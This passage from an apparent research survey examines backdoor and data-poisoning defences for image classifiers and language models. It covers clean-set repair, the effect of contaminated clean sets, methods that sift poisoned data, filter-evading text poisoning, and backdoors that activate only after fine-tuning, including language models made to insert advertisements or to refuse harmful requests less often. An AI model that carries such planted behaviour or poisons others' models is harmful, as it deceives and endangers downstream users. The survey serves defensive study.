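Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT, a widely used language model, with two film-review datasets and three attacks. Attack success rates fell from 90–99% to 10–17%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most about two percentage points. Some of the remaining successes are ordinary classification errors, as with the classifier in the first section. Fine-tuning alone on the same clean examples left attack success rates between 65% and 95%.

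Mixing in the original weights was still better at removing the backdoors from longer reviews, with attack success rates of 8–9%, although it lost slightly more accuracy. Ding and colleagues could make this comparison because BERT's original weights are public. They didn't test a model whose original weights were missing. All three attacks used individual words as triggers, so it is unknown whether word splitting would also break a phrase such as "over three rainy weekends".

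### The size and source of the clean set

Zeng and colleagues varied the number of clean images for one attack on CIFAR-10. Before any defence, the model had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an attack success rate of almost 100%.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse: clean accuracy | Neural Cleanse: attack success | I-BAU: clean accuracy | I-BAU: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.4% | 6.5% | 82.2% | 7.0% |
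| 500 | 78.2% | 25.7% | 80.1% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 84.1% | 99.9% | 76.9% | 4.0% |

With a small set of 100 clean images, Neural Cleanse barely changed the model and left the backdoor in place. I-BAU still removed the backdoor, but it lowered the model's accuracy by eight points. A downloader would notice the lower accuracy by testing the model on other labelled examples, but wouldn't notice that Neural Cleanse had failed without knowing the trigger.

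Newer methods need less data. Yang and colleagues reduced the clean set to ten images, 0.02% of the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% for two attacks. More images mainly improved clean accuracy. Amula and colleagues found that the size of the set made little difference to the prototype method. But MBTSAD used 20% of the training data, which would be 5,000 reviews from the standard training set of IMDb, one of its two datasets. Labelling that many reviews is a lot of work, so the evidence that a handful of examples is enough comes mainly from image classifiers.

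Zeng and colleagues also derived a limit on how often a trigger could still fool the repaired model on new inputs. For a linear classifier, with probability at least $1 - \xi$,

$$\text{error with trigger} \le \hat{R} + \frac{2C_\theta(\chi + C)}{\sqrt{n}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}} .$$

$\hat{R}$ is the error measured on the clean set with the change added, counting correct predictions made by a small margin as errors. $C_\theta$ limits the size of the weights, $\chi$ the size of the inputs and $C$ the size of the trigger. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 5 percentage points for 5,000 examples and 37 for 100. I-BAU's good result with 100 images is therefore an experimental finding with very little formal guarantee. The limit also assumes that the clean examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive.

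The experiments made that assumption easy to meet, because every clean set came from the same benchmark as the suspect model's training data.

| Defence | Clean set in the main tests | Source |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU, with Neural Cleanse for comparison | 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images outside the training set |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 1% | The benchmark's test set |
| Prototype-guided defence | About 5% | The benchmark's training set |
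| MBTSAD | 20% | The benchmark's training set |

It is unclear how many clean examples Logit-Margin Repulsion uses. Yang and colleagues describe a sample of 1% of the test set, which would be 100 CIFAR-10 images, but elsewhere assume about 1% of the training set, which would be 500.

The first two rows support the claim that a defence can work without the original training examples. But a benchmark's test images come from the same collection as its training images and share their size, style and labelling rules. A downloader's own photographs may differ in all of these, and unlabelled or mismatched substitutes raise further problems. The researchers also knew their sets were clean because they had planted the poison themselves. These tests do not measure how a few poisoned examples in a downloader's set can undermine a defence.

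### False alarms on public models

Researchers usually test defences on models they have trained themselves, which may differ from the models people download. For *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 public image classifiers from model libraries, the data-science site Kaggle, GitHub and research papers. They ran Neural Cleanse on models from this collection, and it flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers.

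Zhang and colleagues had assumed that all these models were clean, so they inspected the patches Neural Cleanse had recovered. None looked like a trigger. One mask outlined the digit 8 and another a bird, so the "patch" had to redraw most of the object to change the label. This check could miss a real trigger that covers the whole picture, but it is far more likely that most of the flags were false than that a fifth of ordinary CIFAR-10 models had backdoors.

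The outlier test may explain many of the false alarms. It compares each label's mask size only with those of the other labels, so a large mask can still count as unusually small. It also checks every label, so a ten-label model has ten chances to fail. If a clean model's mask sizes followed a bell curve exactly, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the middle, and about 21% of clean ten-label models would have at least one such label. The CIFAR-10 rate is close to 21%, but this may be a coincidence, since SVHN also has ten labels and its rate is lower.

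False alarms at this rate would overwhelm a hub. If one in every 1,000 classifiers had a backdoor and Neural Cleanse always caught it, scanning 1,000 models would produce one correct alarm and about 209 false ones. Someone would then have to look at the patches. Scanning a small CIFAR-10 model took over 13 minutes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model with ImageNet's 1,000 labels would take at least 100 times as long, or more than 22 hours.

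Someone downloading a single model can inspect a patch by hand, or could skip detection and repair the model as a precaution. Repair would reduce clean accuracy, perhaps by more than the published figures suggest, because those come from backdoored models. Logit-Margin Repulsion always selects a suspected target class, so in a clean model it would suppress a class that no backdoor targets before trying to restore it.

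Zhang and colleagues also tried STRIP and NEO, two methods that examine individual inputs for triggers, and neither raised a false alarm. But they tested both only on clean images, so either method could easily have passed a backdoored model too.

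## What happens when the clean set contains a few poisoned examples

Even a few poisoned examples in a supposedly clean set can undermine a defence. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much contamination it takes to break a defence and how well people and software can pick out clean examples, then proposed a better way to pick them. Yi Zeng, the first author, also led the work on I-BAU, one of the defences tested.

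### Five defences with contaminated sets

The five defences use their clean examples in different ways:

- The frequency detector searches a training set for poisoned images, using the unusual fine patterns that triggers leave in a picture.
- MNTD trains 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones, and learns from them to recognise a backdoored model.
- Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the model to ignore it.
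- I-BAU trains the model to withstand the most harmful change it can find.
- MW-Net deals with wrong labels rather than backdoors. It uses clean examples to decide how much each training example should count.

The tests of the first four used BadNets, a standard attack that stamps a small patch on some training images and changes their labels to the attacker's target. In the tests of MW-Net, 20% of the training images had random wrong labels.

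| Defence | Measure | Baseline | Result with a clean set | Poison in the set | Result with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Share of poisoned images caught (higher is better) | 50% (guessing) | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUC (higher is better) | 50% (guessing) | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 97.4% (no defence) | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
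| I-BAU | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 97.4% (no defence) | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy (higher is better) | 69.99% (no defence) | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

The AUC is the probability that MNTD finds a randomly chosen backdoored model more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

With one poisoned image among its 100 clean ones, the frequency detector caught about three in every 100 poisoned images, while guessing would have caught 50. A result this far below chance suggests that the detector had learned to treat the trigger as a feature of clean images.

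I-BAU failed with even less contamination. It treats every label in its set as correct, so a photograph stamped with the trigger and given the attacker's label teaches the model the association that the repair is meant to remove. Neural Cleanse did somewhat better, with nearly four times as much poison. Zeng and colleagues think this is because it stamps its reconstructed trigger on more of the images, which gives the model more correct examples to outweigh the poisoned ones.

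According to the study's summary, performance deteriorates dramatically when less than 1% of the clean set is poisoned, and *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, repeats this for all five defences. The table supports the claim only for I-BAU. The poisoning rate was exactly 1% for the frequency detector and MNTD, 3% for Neural Cleanse, and 20% for MW-Net, which was still 12 points more accurate than no defence. Because the table gives only one rate for each defence, it also can't show how gradually they fail or which is the most robust.

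### Purity and quantity

In the I-BAU test, eight poisoned images undermined the defence even though the other 992 were clean. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate to 4% with only 100 clean images. The datasets and attacks differ, but the comparison suggests that a defender with 1,000 doubtful images would do better to use only the 100 most trustworthy.

A defender can usually be this strict because most defences need fewer than 1,000 clean examples, often less than 1% of the training set. Wrongly discarding thousands of clean images therefore does little harm. The important measure is precision, the share of selected examples that are clean.

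The size of the clean set matters more in computer security. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested a repair called Selective Amnesia on a model that detects traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The repair makes the model forget its task by training it on random labels, then teaches it the task again with clean data. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not remove the backdoor completely. A large clean set is expensive because checking network records for tampering takes an expert, whereas almost anyone can check a photograph of a car.

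### Picking clean examples by eye or with software

Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, used a different attack on each set to poison 100 of its images, and gave each set to three people. The participants saw every image with its label and judged whether it was clean.

The researchers also tried using each of five existing outlier-detection methods to choose the 1,000 most normal-looking images from a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. In the table's last column, 100% means the selection contained as much poison as a random one, and 0% means it contained none.

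| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images that people missed | Poison in the software's selection, relative to a random one |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8% | 20% to 451% |
| Images only | Over 86% | 0% to 1,000% |
| Images and labels | 11% | 3% to 733% |

Participants were good at spotting mislabelled images, such as a cat labelled "dog". But when the attacker had made faint changes to a picture and left its correct label in place, they missed nearly 90% of the poisoned images, only slightly fewer than someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would have missed.

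People also rejected about 9% of the clean images. If this rate applied to every set, inspection would reduce contamination from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks that change both images and labels, which is still more than the 0.8% that broke I-BAU. For attacks that change only images, contamination would fall only to about 9.5%. Inspection works better on a cleaner source. With the same error rates, a set with 1% of the easily spotted kind of poison would end up with about 0.1%. People might also do better with larger images, since the study used only CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels.

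The software for selecting clean images performed unpredictably across attacks. One method compares each image with a reconstructed typical image of its class. Under an attack called Narcissus, which makes faint changes to correctly labelled images, this method selected only poisoned images for the target class. Another method selected only clean images under one attack of this kind but did worse than chance under several other attacks. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell which method to trust.

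*SAGE* learns from a small set of examples that someone has checked and labelled as clean or poisoned, so it does not require a pure set. Poisoned examples that the checker finds become useful evidence, but any that the checker misses are still labelled clean. *SAGE* acknowledges that checking is unreliable for the attacks it studies.

### How Meta-Sift selects clean examples

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures labelled "stop sign", and 50 of them are really cars with a sticker. A model trained on the 950 real stop signs will make large errors on the 50 cars. Meta-Sift looks for the division of a dataset that produces this effect most strongly:

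1. **Split the data.** Let $D$ be the whole dataset and $B$ the part used for training. The ideal split solves

$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta_B, z), \qquad \theta_B = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z),$$

where $z$ is an example with its label, $L$ is the model's loss and $\theta_B$ are the weights learned from $B$. The training part must contain at least half of the data and equally many examples of each class.

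2. **Replace the split with weights.** Nobody could train a model for every possible split, so Meta-Sift gives each example $z_i$ a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\max_{v} \sum_i (1 - v_i)\, L(\theta_v, z_i), \qquad \theta_v = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i v_i\, L(\theta, z_i).$$

Each example's weight ranges from 0 (entirely in the test part) to 1 (entirely in the training part). A small neural network calculates the weight from the example's loss, so there is no need to adjust 50,000 separate weights for CIFAR-10.

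3. **Train the model and the weights together.** The classifier first goes through the data once with every weight set to 1. In a second pass, Meta-Sift makes a trial update of the classifier for each batch, uses the result to adjust the weighting network, and then updates the classifier with the new weights. Stopping after this pass leaves most weights high, in keeping with the assumption that most examples are clean.

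4. **Combine several opinions.** Meta-Sift repeats the training with different random choices, usually five times. Each trained pair of classifier and weighting network then scores a copy of the dataset with randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred images. Meta-Sift averages the weights and selects the highest-scoring examples of each class. A clean image is more likely to keep a high weight through all these changes.

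The method assumes that poison shifts the data distribution, so that a model trained only on clean examples predicts the poisoned ones badly. It also assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in every class.

The 1,000 selected images contained no poison in any of the reported tests that met the second condition, even when 40% of CIFAR-10 or of its target class was poisoned. The tests covered 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, as well as datasets of traffic signs, faces and larger photographs. When Zeng and colleagues used the selected traffic signs for I-BAU, the attack success rate fell to 10.7%, slightly below the 12.6% with examples known to be clean. A random selection from the poisoned dataset left the rate at 96.6%.

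The shift is smaller when the attacker keeps the correct labels. On the traffic signs, Meta-Sift separated BadNets images from clean ones almost perfectly, but under Narcissus it stayed precise only when selecting up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. That is plenty for a defence like I-BAU but too little to train a good new model. The method failed once half of the data was poisoned, when its selections contained 24% to 63% as much poison as a random selection.

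Zeng and colleagues also tried to fool Meta-Sift by adding noise to poisoned images so that it would give them high weights. Meta-Sift still selected only clean images in all six tests. Some of these results are weak evidence for the defence, because the noise also ruined the attack. For Narcissus, the noise cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 10% before any defence was applied. The two BadNets tests are better evidence, since the disguised attack still worked about 90% of the time.

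### Growing a trusted core

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a user who downloads an image encoder (a network that turns pictures into numerical features) and trains a small classifier on top of it. Both the encoder and the user's own dataset may be poisoned, and the user's computer is too weak to retrain the whole encoder.

Even a guaranteed clean set may not help when only the last layers of a network can change. In one test, two leading poison detectors each had 1,000 clean images to help them find the poisoned images in a dataset attacked with BadNets. ASSET found 32% of them, and the other detector found none. Both detectors rely on training a network until clean and poisoned examples behave differently, which works poorly when most of the layers are fixed.

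The proposed defence, T-Core, starts with the few examples that look most trustworthy:

1. It groups the images of each class by their activations in several layers and keeps those that fall into the largest group in every layer. It then favours images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer, and selects the top 1% as seeds.
2. It trains the classifier on the rest of the data while teaching it wrong labels for the seeds. With $h$ as the full network, the combined loss is

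$$\lambda\, \ell(h(x), y) + (1-\lambda)\, \ell(h(x'), y^*),$$

where $x$ is an untrusted image with label $y$, and $x'$ is a seed with a deliberately wrong label $y^*$. This interferes with what the classifier knows about clean images, so the images with the highest loss are very likely to be clean. T-Core adds them to the seeds and repeats the step until it has 10% of the dataset.

3. It damages the encoder's performance by changing a small set of scaling parameters. It then uses the trusted images to find which channels (groups of neurons that detect a particular feature) help most in restoring it. About 90% of the channels pass as trusted, and T-Core resets and retrains the others.
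4. It trains the classifier and the reset channels on the trusted images, adding more images as the model improves, until it has used 90% of the dataset.

T-Core's seeds contained no poison in 212 of 225 tests with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned. Zhang and colleagues report that their selection outperformed Meta-Sift under these conditions. Failures were somewhat more common on SVHN, whose house-number photographs often include neighbouring digits. Any poison in the seeds can cause errors in later steps, which all rely on them. T-Core also assumes, as Meta-Sift does, that poisoned examples are a minority in each class.

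### Asking an outside model

CLIP is a public model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, without any training on the task. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use it to check a poisoned dataset. Each image $x$ with label $y$ gets two scores:

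$$S_{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x), \qquad S_{\text{model}} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x).$$

A high CLIP score means that the label is implausible according to CLIP, as it would be for a car labelled "stop sign". The second score comes from the suspect model early in its training. A very low second score is suspicious because a model learns a trigger faster than ordinary features, even when the label is correct. Images with neither warning sign form the clean part. The defence retrains the model on this part and makes it unlearn the most suspicious images, using CLIP's outputs as a guide.

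Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, without a loss of clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues also gave the clean part to four other defences that normally need a verified clean set, with mixed results. Three did better with it than with known clean data equal to 5% of the training set. I-BAU did worse, as the average success rate of attacks against it rose from 17.3% to 23.3%. For attacks that change only labels, the rate rose from 6.6% to 43.4%.

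The split-off part held about 70% of the dataset, far more than the verified set, but it could contain poisoned examples that the split had missed. I-BAU's poor result is consistent with its sensitivity to contamination in the Meta-Sift tests. The other three defences may have gained more from the extra data than they lost from the remaining poison.

The method can work even when CLIP is inaccurate. It still worked on a set of 200 classes after added noise had reduced CLIP's accuracy to 7.5%. But on SVHN, where CLIP was right 13.4% of the time and guessing would give 10%, one of three attacks still succeeded every time.

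The defender also has to trust CLIP. Xu and colleagues tested the defence with backdoored versions of CLIP, and it still removed the suspect model's backdoor without passing on CLIP's. These tests used the simple BadNets patch, which the suspect model's score can expose without CLIP's help, so they provide little evidence that the defence would work against a subtler backdoor shared by both models.

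### Poison that informed filters missed

These selection methods all depend on a detectable difference between clean and poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues created text data in which filters could hardly find such a difference. They told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary prompts, then removed every answer that recognisably referred to the target. One remaining answer just converts 15 °C to 59 °F. Models trained on these answers still came to prefer the target, even when a different developer had made the model that wrote them.

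The strongest filters had information that no real defender would have. One was a language model that was given the target, the attack method and examples. It flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers, depending on the target. Another compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset and flagged 4.3% to 5.4%. These rates were similar to the false-alarm rates of simpler versions of the two filters, which flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of clean data respectively. The language-model filter caught every poisoned example in several datasets made with other attacks, so it was not weak in general.

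To measure the effect, Draganov and colleagues asked the trained models 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite ...". The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 named the target. That share was close to zero when the model was trained on clean data.

| Target | After removing 10% of the data at random | After the informed language-model filter | After another model paraphrased every answer |
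|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing considerably reduced some preferences but did not reliably remove them. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%.

The study did not test Meta-Sift, so these results do not refute it. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned and had no clean subset for it to find. Half of the data was poisoned in a backdoor version, where one subject in the prompt activated a preference about another. The share of poisoned examples also mattered, as 2,000 mixed with 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. This differs from Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more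 than their share. The attack therefore mainly threatens developers who adopt a whole dataset from one source, such as a collection of answers that someone else generated.

Questioning the trained model sometimes revealed poisoning that the data filters had missed. When the researchers asked models with a planted preference for Reagan about their favourite things, another language model flagged the answers as suspicious in every test. It also flagged answers from an unpoisoned model in 30% of tests. Questioning worked much less well on the backdoored models, which showed the preference mainly when a prompt contained the trigger.

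### Sifting requires the dataset

Meta-Sift, T-Core and CLIP-guided separation all help people who have the data. A developer who fine-tunes a base model on 20,000 customer-service conversations could in principle sift them before training, although all three methods have been demonstrated only on images. Someone who later downloads the finished model has no training data to sift. T-Core can help someone who downloads an encoder, but only because that person also has a dataset for training the classifier.

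A downloader could still use Meta-Sift to filter new examples collected for a defence such as I-BAU. Meta-Sift trains its own classifiers, so it needs neither the suspect model nor that model's training data. From 20,000 web photographs, it might select a reliable set of 1,000. Filtering would not change the model, so the downloader would still need I-BAU or another defence to remove a backdoor.

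## Backdoors that appear only after the next user adapts the model

A defence with a clean reference set can still miss a backdoor that is inactive during the check. A publisher can plant behaviour that appears only once someone adapts the model for a new task. Until then, the hub that scans the upload and the person who tests the download both examine a model that behaves normally.

### BadBone's two conditions

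*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a backdoor into image classifiers. It works only if the user has adapted the model by prompt learning and the trigger appears in the picture.

Visual prompt learning reuses an existing classifier, the backbone, without changing its weights. The user learns a border of coloured pixels that steers the backbone towards the new task when added to each picture. The adapted model is

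$$F(x) = h\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x))\big),$$

where $g_\phi$ adds a border with pixel values $\phi$ to the picture $x$, $f_\theta$ is the backbone with weights $\theta$, and $h$ translates the backbone's classes into the user's. Training adjusts only $\phi$, so it takes less computing power than fine-tuning, and one backbone can serve many tasks.

The attacker supplies the backbone and knows roughly what the user will do with it but cannot influence the border, so the attacker runs the adaptation in advance on similar pictures. Yang and colleagues tested three backbones trained on ImageNet (ResNet18, ResNet50 and BiT-M-RN50), which they adapted to CIFAR-10, SVHN and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures showing ten kinds of land use. The trigger was a small white square in the corner. The table shows the results for ResNet50 after adaptation.

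| Task | Attack success, clean backbone | Attack success, BadBone | Clean accuracy, clean backbone | Clean accuracy, BadBone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| SVHN | 23.0% | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| EuroSAT | 10.7% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

The poisoned backbone was much better than the clean one at the user's task because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. A user who compared them would probably choose the poisoned one. Its accuracy was about four percentage points lower on ImageNet, the original task, but only someone who tested it on that task would notice.

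The attacker doesn't need pictures from the same collection. When Yang and colleagues prepared ResNet18 with a different set of everyday photographs, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, though the accuracy advantage disappeared. When they used photographs of faces, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, but the adapted model's accuracy was only 11.5%, close to guessing.

The researchers tested the backbone before adaptation by putting the white square on ImageNet pictures and leaving out the border. The CIFAR-10 backdoor sent 0.10% of them to the target class, the same share as a clean model and about what any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would get without a backdoor. This figure and the 99% come from different tasks, so they don't measure a change on the same pictures.

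In the test before adaptation, the clean and backdoored versions of ResNet50 both misclassified exactly 24.16% of the ImageNet pictures with the white square. But the backdoored version misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and a white square should not make a model more accurate. One of these figures may be wrong, which weakens the evidence that the backdoor is completely inactive before adaptation.

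### Six defences against BadBone

Clean examples are of little use before adaptation. A downloader could run Neural Cleanse on the backbone with verified ImageNet pictures, but the method would search for a patch that changes the predicted ImageNet label. If the white square does not yet change that label, the search would not find it.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the defences failed because the backdoor stays hidden until the model is adapted. That explanation doesn't fit the three detectors, because Yang and colleagues ran them on six models already adapted to CIFAR-10, with the border in place. For each backbone, one version of the attack made the model assign triggered pictures to a chosen class, and another only made it misclassify them. The three repair methods, however, did run on the backbone before adaptation.

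| Defence | How it works | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a label with an unusually small patch | After adaptation | Passed all six models, with anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.45 (the threshold is 2) |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger, using 50 clean pictures | After adaptation | Passed all six models |
| MNTD | Learns from 200 clean and 200 backdoored models | After adaptation | 98% and 100% of its 50 classifiers flagged the two BiT models, but only 2% to 40% flagged each ResNet model |
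| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy on clean pictures, then trains the suspect model to imitate it | Before adaptation | Left ResNet50's attack success rate at 99.1% and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP | Prunes channels that seem too sensitive to small changes | Before adaptation | Stopped the attack on ResNet18, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Makes the model unlearn examples that look poisoned | Before adaptation | Did not remove the backdoor from ResNet18 and reduced accuracy to 13.9% |

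It is unclear why Neural Cleanse failed on models whose backdoor was already active. Perhaps a learned border makes a model easy to push towards any class, so the attacker's shortcut no longer stands out, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

CLP did better than its loss of 25 points suggests. In the main tests, a clean ResNet18 reached only 54.1% on CIFAR-10 after prompt learning, so CLP may have removed mostly the extra accuracy that came from the attacker's training. The comparison is rough because the CLP test started from a different accuracy than the main tests.

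The attack depends on the user choosing prompt learning and following the publisher's recommended translation between classes. Help Net Security reports no known case of it in a deployed system.

### Fine-tuning as the activating condition

Fine-tuning can also activate planted behaviour without a trigger in the input. In *Watch your steps* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues prepared small language models that behaved normally until someone fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attacker simulated fine-tuning while preparing the model, but did not know which dataset the user would choose.

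One attack made the model mention McDonald's in unrelated answers, and another made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred. It includes a clean model for the second attack because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

| User's fine-tuning data | Advertising, attacked Llama-3.2-1B | Advertising, attacked Phi-2 | Harmful answers, clean Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful answers, attacked Llama-3.2-3B |
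|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The advertising did not appear after fine-tuning on general instructions, probably because those examples teach the model to answer ordinary questions without it. A third attack, which made models refuse harmless requests, was weaker and reached at most 25%.

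The advertising attack worked much less often under some training choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust to them. With the default settings, Llama-3.2-1B advertised in 13% to 44% of answers after fine-tuning on programming, mathematics or medical questions. Training a LoRA add-on instead of all the weights reduced this to between 0.2% and 8.8%. Each of the three other learning rates they tried kept it below 5%. The attack therefore mainly endangers people who keep common defaults, and there may be many of them. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

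Preparing Llama-3.2-3B also lowered its score on a test of school mathematics from 68.5% to 56.4% before any user fine-tuned it. A downloader could notice the drop by comparing the model with the original release, but might attribute it to ordinary fine-tuning.

*Dormant Backdoor* (2026) presents another attack that fine-tuning activates, and the attacker doesn't need to know the user's task. It criticises earlier attacks of this type for assuming access to the distribution of the user's data. That criticism doesn't apply to Gloaguen and colleagues' attack, which worked best when the attacker simulated the user's fine-tuning with a general dataset.

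### Base models that expose private training data

A poisoned base model can also harm the next user without giving any wrong answers. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) changed base models to make it easier to tell which records someone later used for fine-tuning. An attacker who already has a person's record could learn, for example, that it was in a hospital's training data and that the person was probably a patient there.

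This type of attack, called membership inference, works because a fine-tuned model usually fits its training examples better than other examples. The poisoned base model widens that gap for records the attacker has chosen. The attacker then only needs to query the finished model and see how confident its answers are.

Wen and colleagues measured the share of training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging 1% of records outside the training data. For a small language model fine-tuned on text containing personal details, the share rose from 4.9% with a clean base model to 87.4% with a poisoned one. Each of those records appeared ten times in the training text, which makes them easier to identify than records that appear once. For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the share rose from 18.8% to 50.3%, while accuracy after fine-tuning was almost the same, at 75.0% and 74.8%.

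Testing the model on clean examples with correct labels can't expose this attack, even after fine-tuning, because the attack makes the model leak information about its training records rather than give wrong answers. To detect it, the user would have to measure how much the model leaks.

### Testing again after adaptation

Repeating the check works best when the behaviour needs no trigger. If an adapted model inserts an advertisement in 11% of ordinary answers, a test with 50 prompts has a 99.7% chance of producing at least one advertisement. At 0.2%, the lowest rate among the LoRA results, the chance is only about 10%. The prompts also have to cover more than the user's own task, because someone who fine-tunes a model for mathematics and tests it only on mathematics could miss the advertising.

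Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so the user can stop fine-tuning early and test the model. They also suggest trying to activate the behaviour with less compute by quantizing the model or adding random noise to its weights. The noise test makes sense against their own attack because they trained the model to misbehave when its weights were randomly changed. An attacker could leave out that part of the training, but when it was left out, the advertising rate after fine-tuning on medical questions fell from 44% to 11%.

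These backdoors are much harder to notice when they also need a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues could restrict the advertising to prompts containing a keyword, so a user who didn't know the keyword would see only normal answers. BadBone's backdoor is likewise hidden from users who don't know its trigger. Among the detectors tried after adaptation, only MNTD gave a clear warning, and only for two of the six models.

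MNTD needed 400 comparison models to give that warning for CIFAR-10, and a user with a different task would need a new set. Prompt learning for ResNet18 took about 49 minutes for 100 rounds on one high-end graphics processor, so a check could take far more computation than the adaptation. The hub cannot run the check once for everyone, because it depends on a border that each user learns from their own data.

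Testing for privacy leaks would take extra training too. The user knows which records were in the dataset, so they could run a membership test and compare the result with one from another base model fine-tuned on the same records. Wen and colleagues used 16 additional models for such tests on CLIP. A smaller test would need less training but could miss a leak that affects only a few records.

### Fine-tuning, compression and merging

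Attackers have long designed backdoors to withstand the routine changes that a downloader might hope would destroy them. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, linked the trigger to a fixed internal output of BERT and similar language models instead of to a label. Any classifier later built on that output could inherit the backdoor, although the attacker would not know in advance which label the trigger would produce.

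In more recent work, the effect of clean fine-tuning on a backdoor depends strongly on the model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a particular person's voice as the trigger for false transcripts, then fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean recordings. In Whisper-medium, a transcription model, fine-tuning on recordings unrelated to the attack reduced the attack's success rates for two target speakers from 55% to 2% and from 66% to 0%. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that takes audio directly, the same recordings reduced them only from 42% to 19% and from 51% to 46%.

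The choice of recordings also mattered for the Qwen model. Clean interviews with other celebrities nearly removed the backdoor for the first speaker, but left it with a 30% success rate for the second. Adding clean recordings of the target's own voice brought both rates to zero. A downloader would not know whose voice to include. With just two speakers, the study can't show how common such differences are.

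Longer fine-tuning weakened the advertising attack but did not reliably remove it. Increasing the number of steps from 2,000 to 10,000 reduced the rate from 26% to 8% with mathematics data, but only from 44% to 31% with medical questions. The pretraining backdoor also lasted through three stages of clean training, so ordinary fine-tuning is a poor safeguard. Deliberate removal differs because the defender can choose data to remove the backdoor.

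Compression can activate a backdoor, as it did with the three dormant ones in the Logit-Margin Repulsion tests. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a similar attack aimed at the GGUF format. There is also little reason to expect quantization to remove an ordinary backdoor, since it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour.

Merging may dilute a backdoor, and some defences average models for this reason. If a merged model takes half of a poisoned parent's weight changes, the attack success rate need not fall by half, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. The effect of merging on a backdoor that fine-tuning would activate is less clear. The merge could weaken the backdoor, or change the weights enough to activate it.

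### Test results for a family of models

A clean test result applies only to the exact model tested. If a hub scans a base model with 146 descendants, such as Granite 3.1, it has checked one model out of 147. Labelling the descendants "clean" too would be misleading, even if every later developer was honest.

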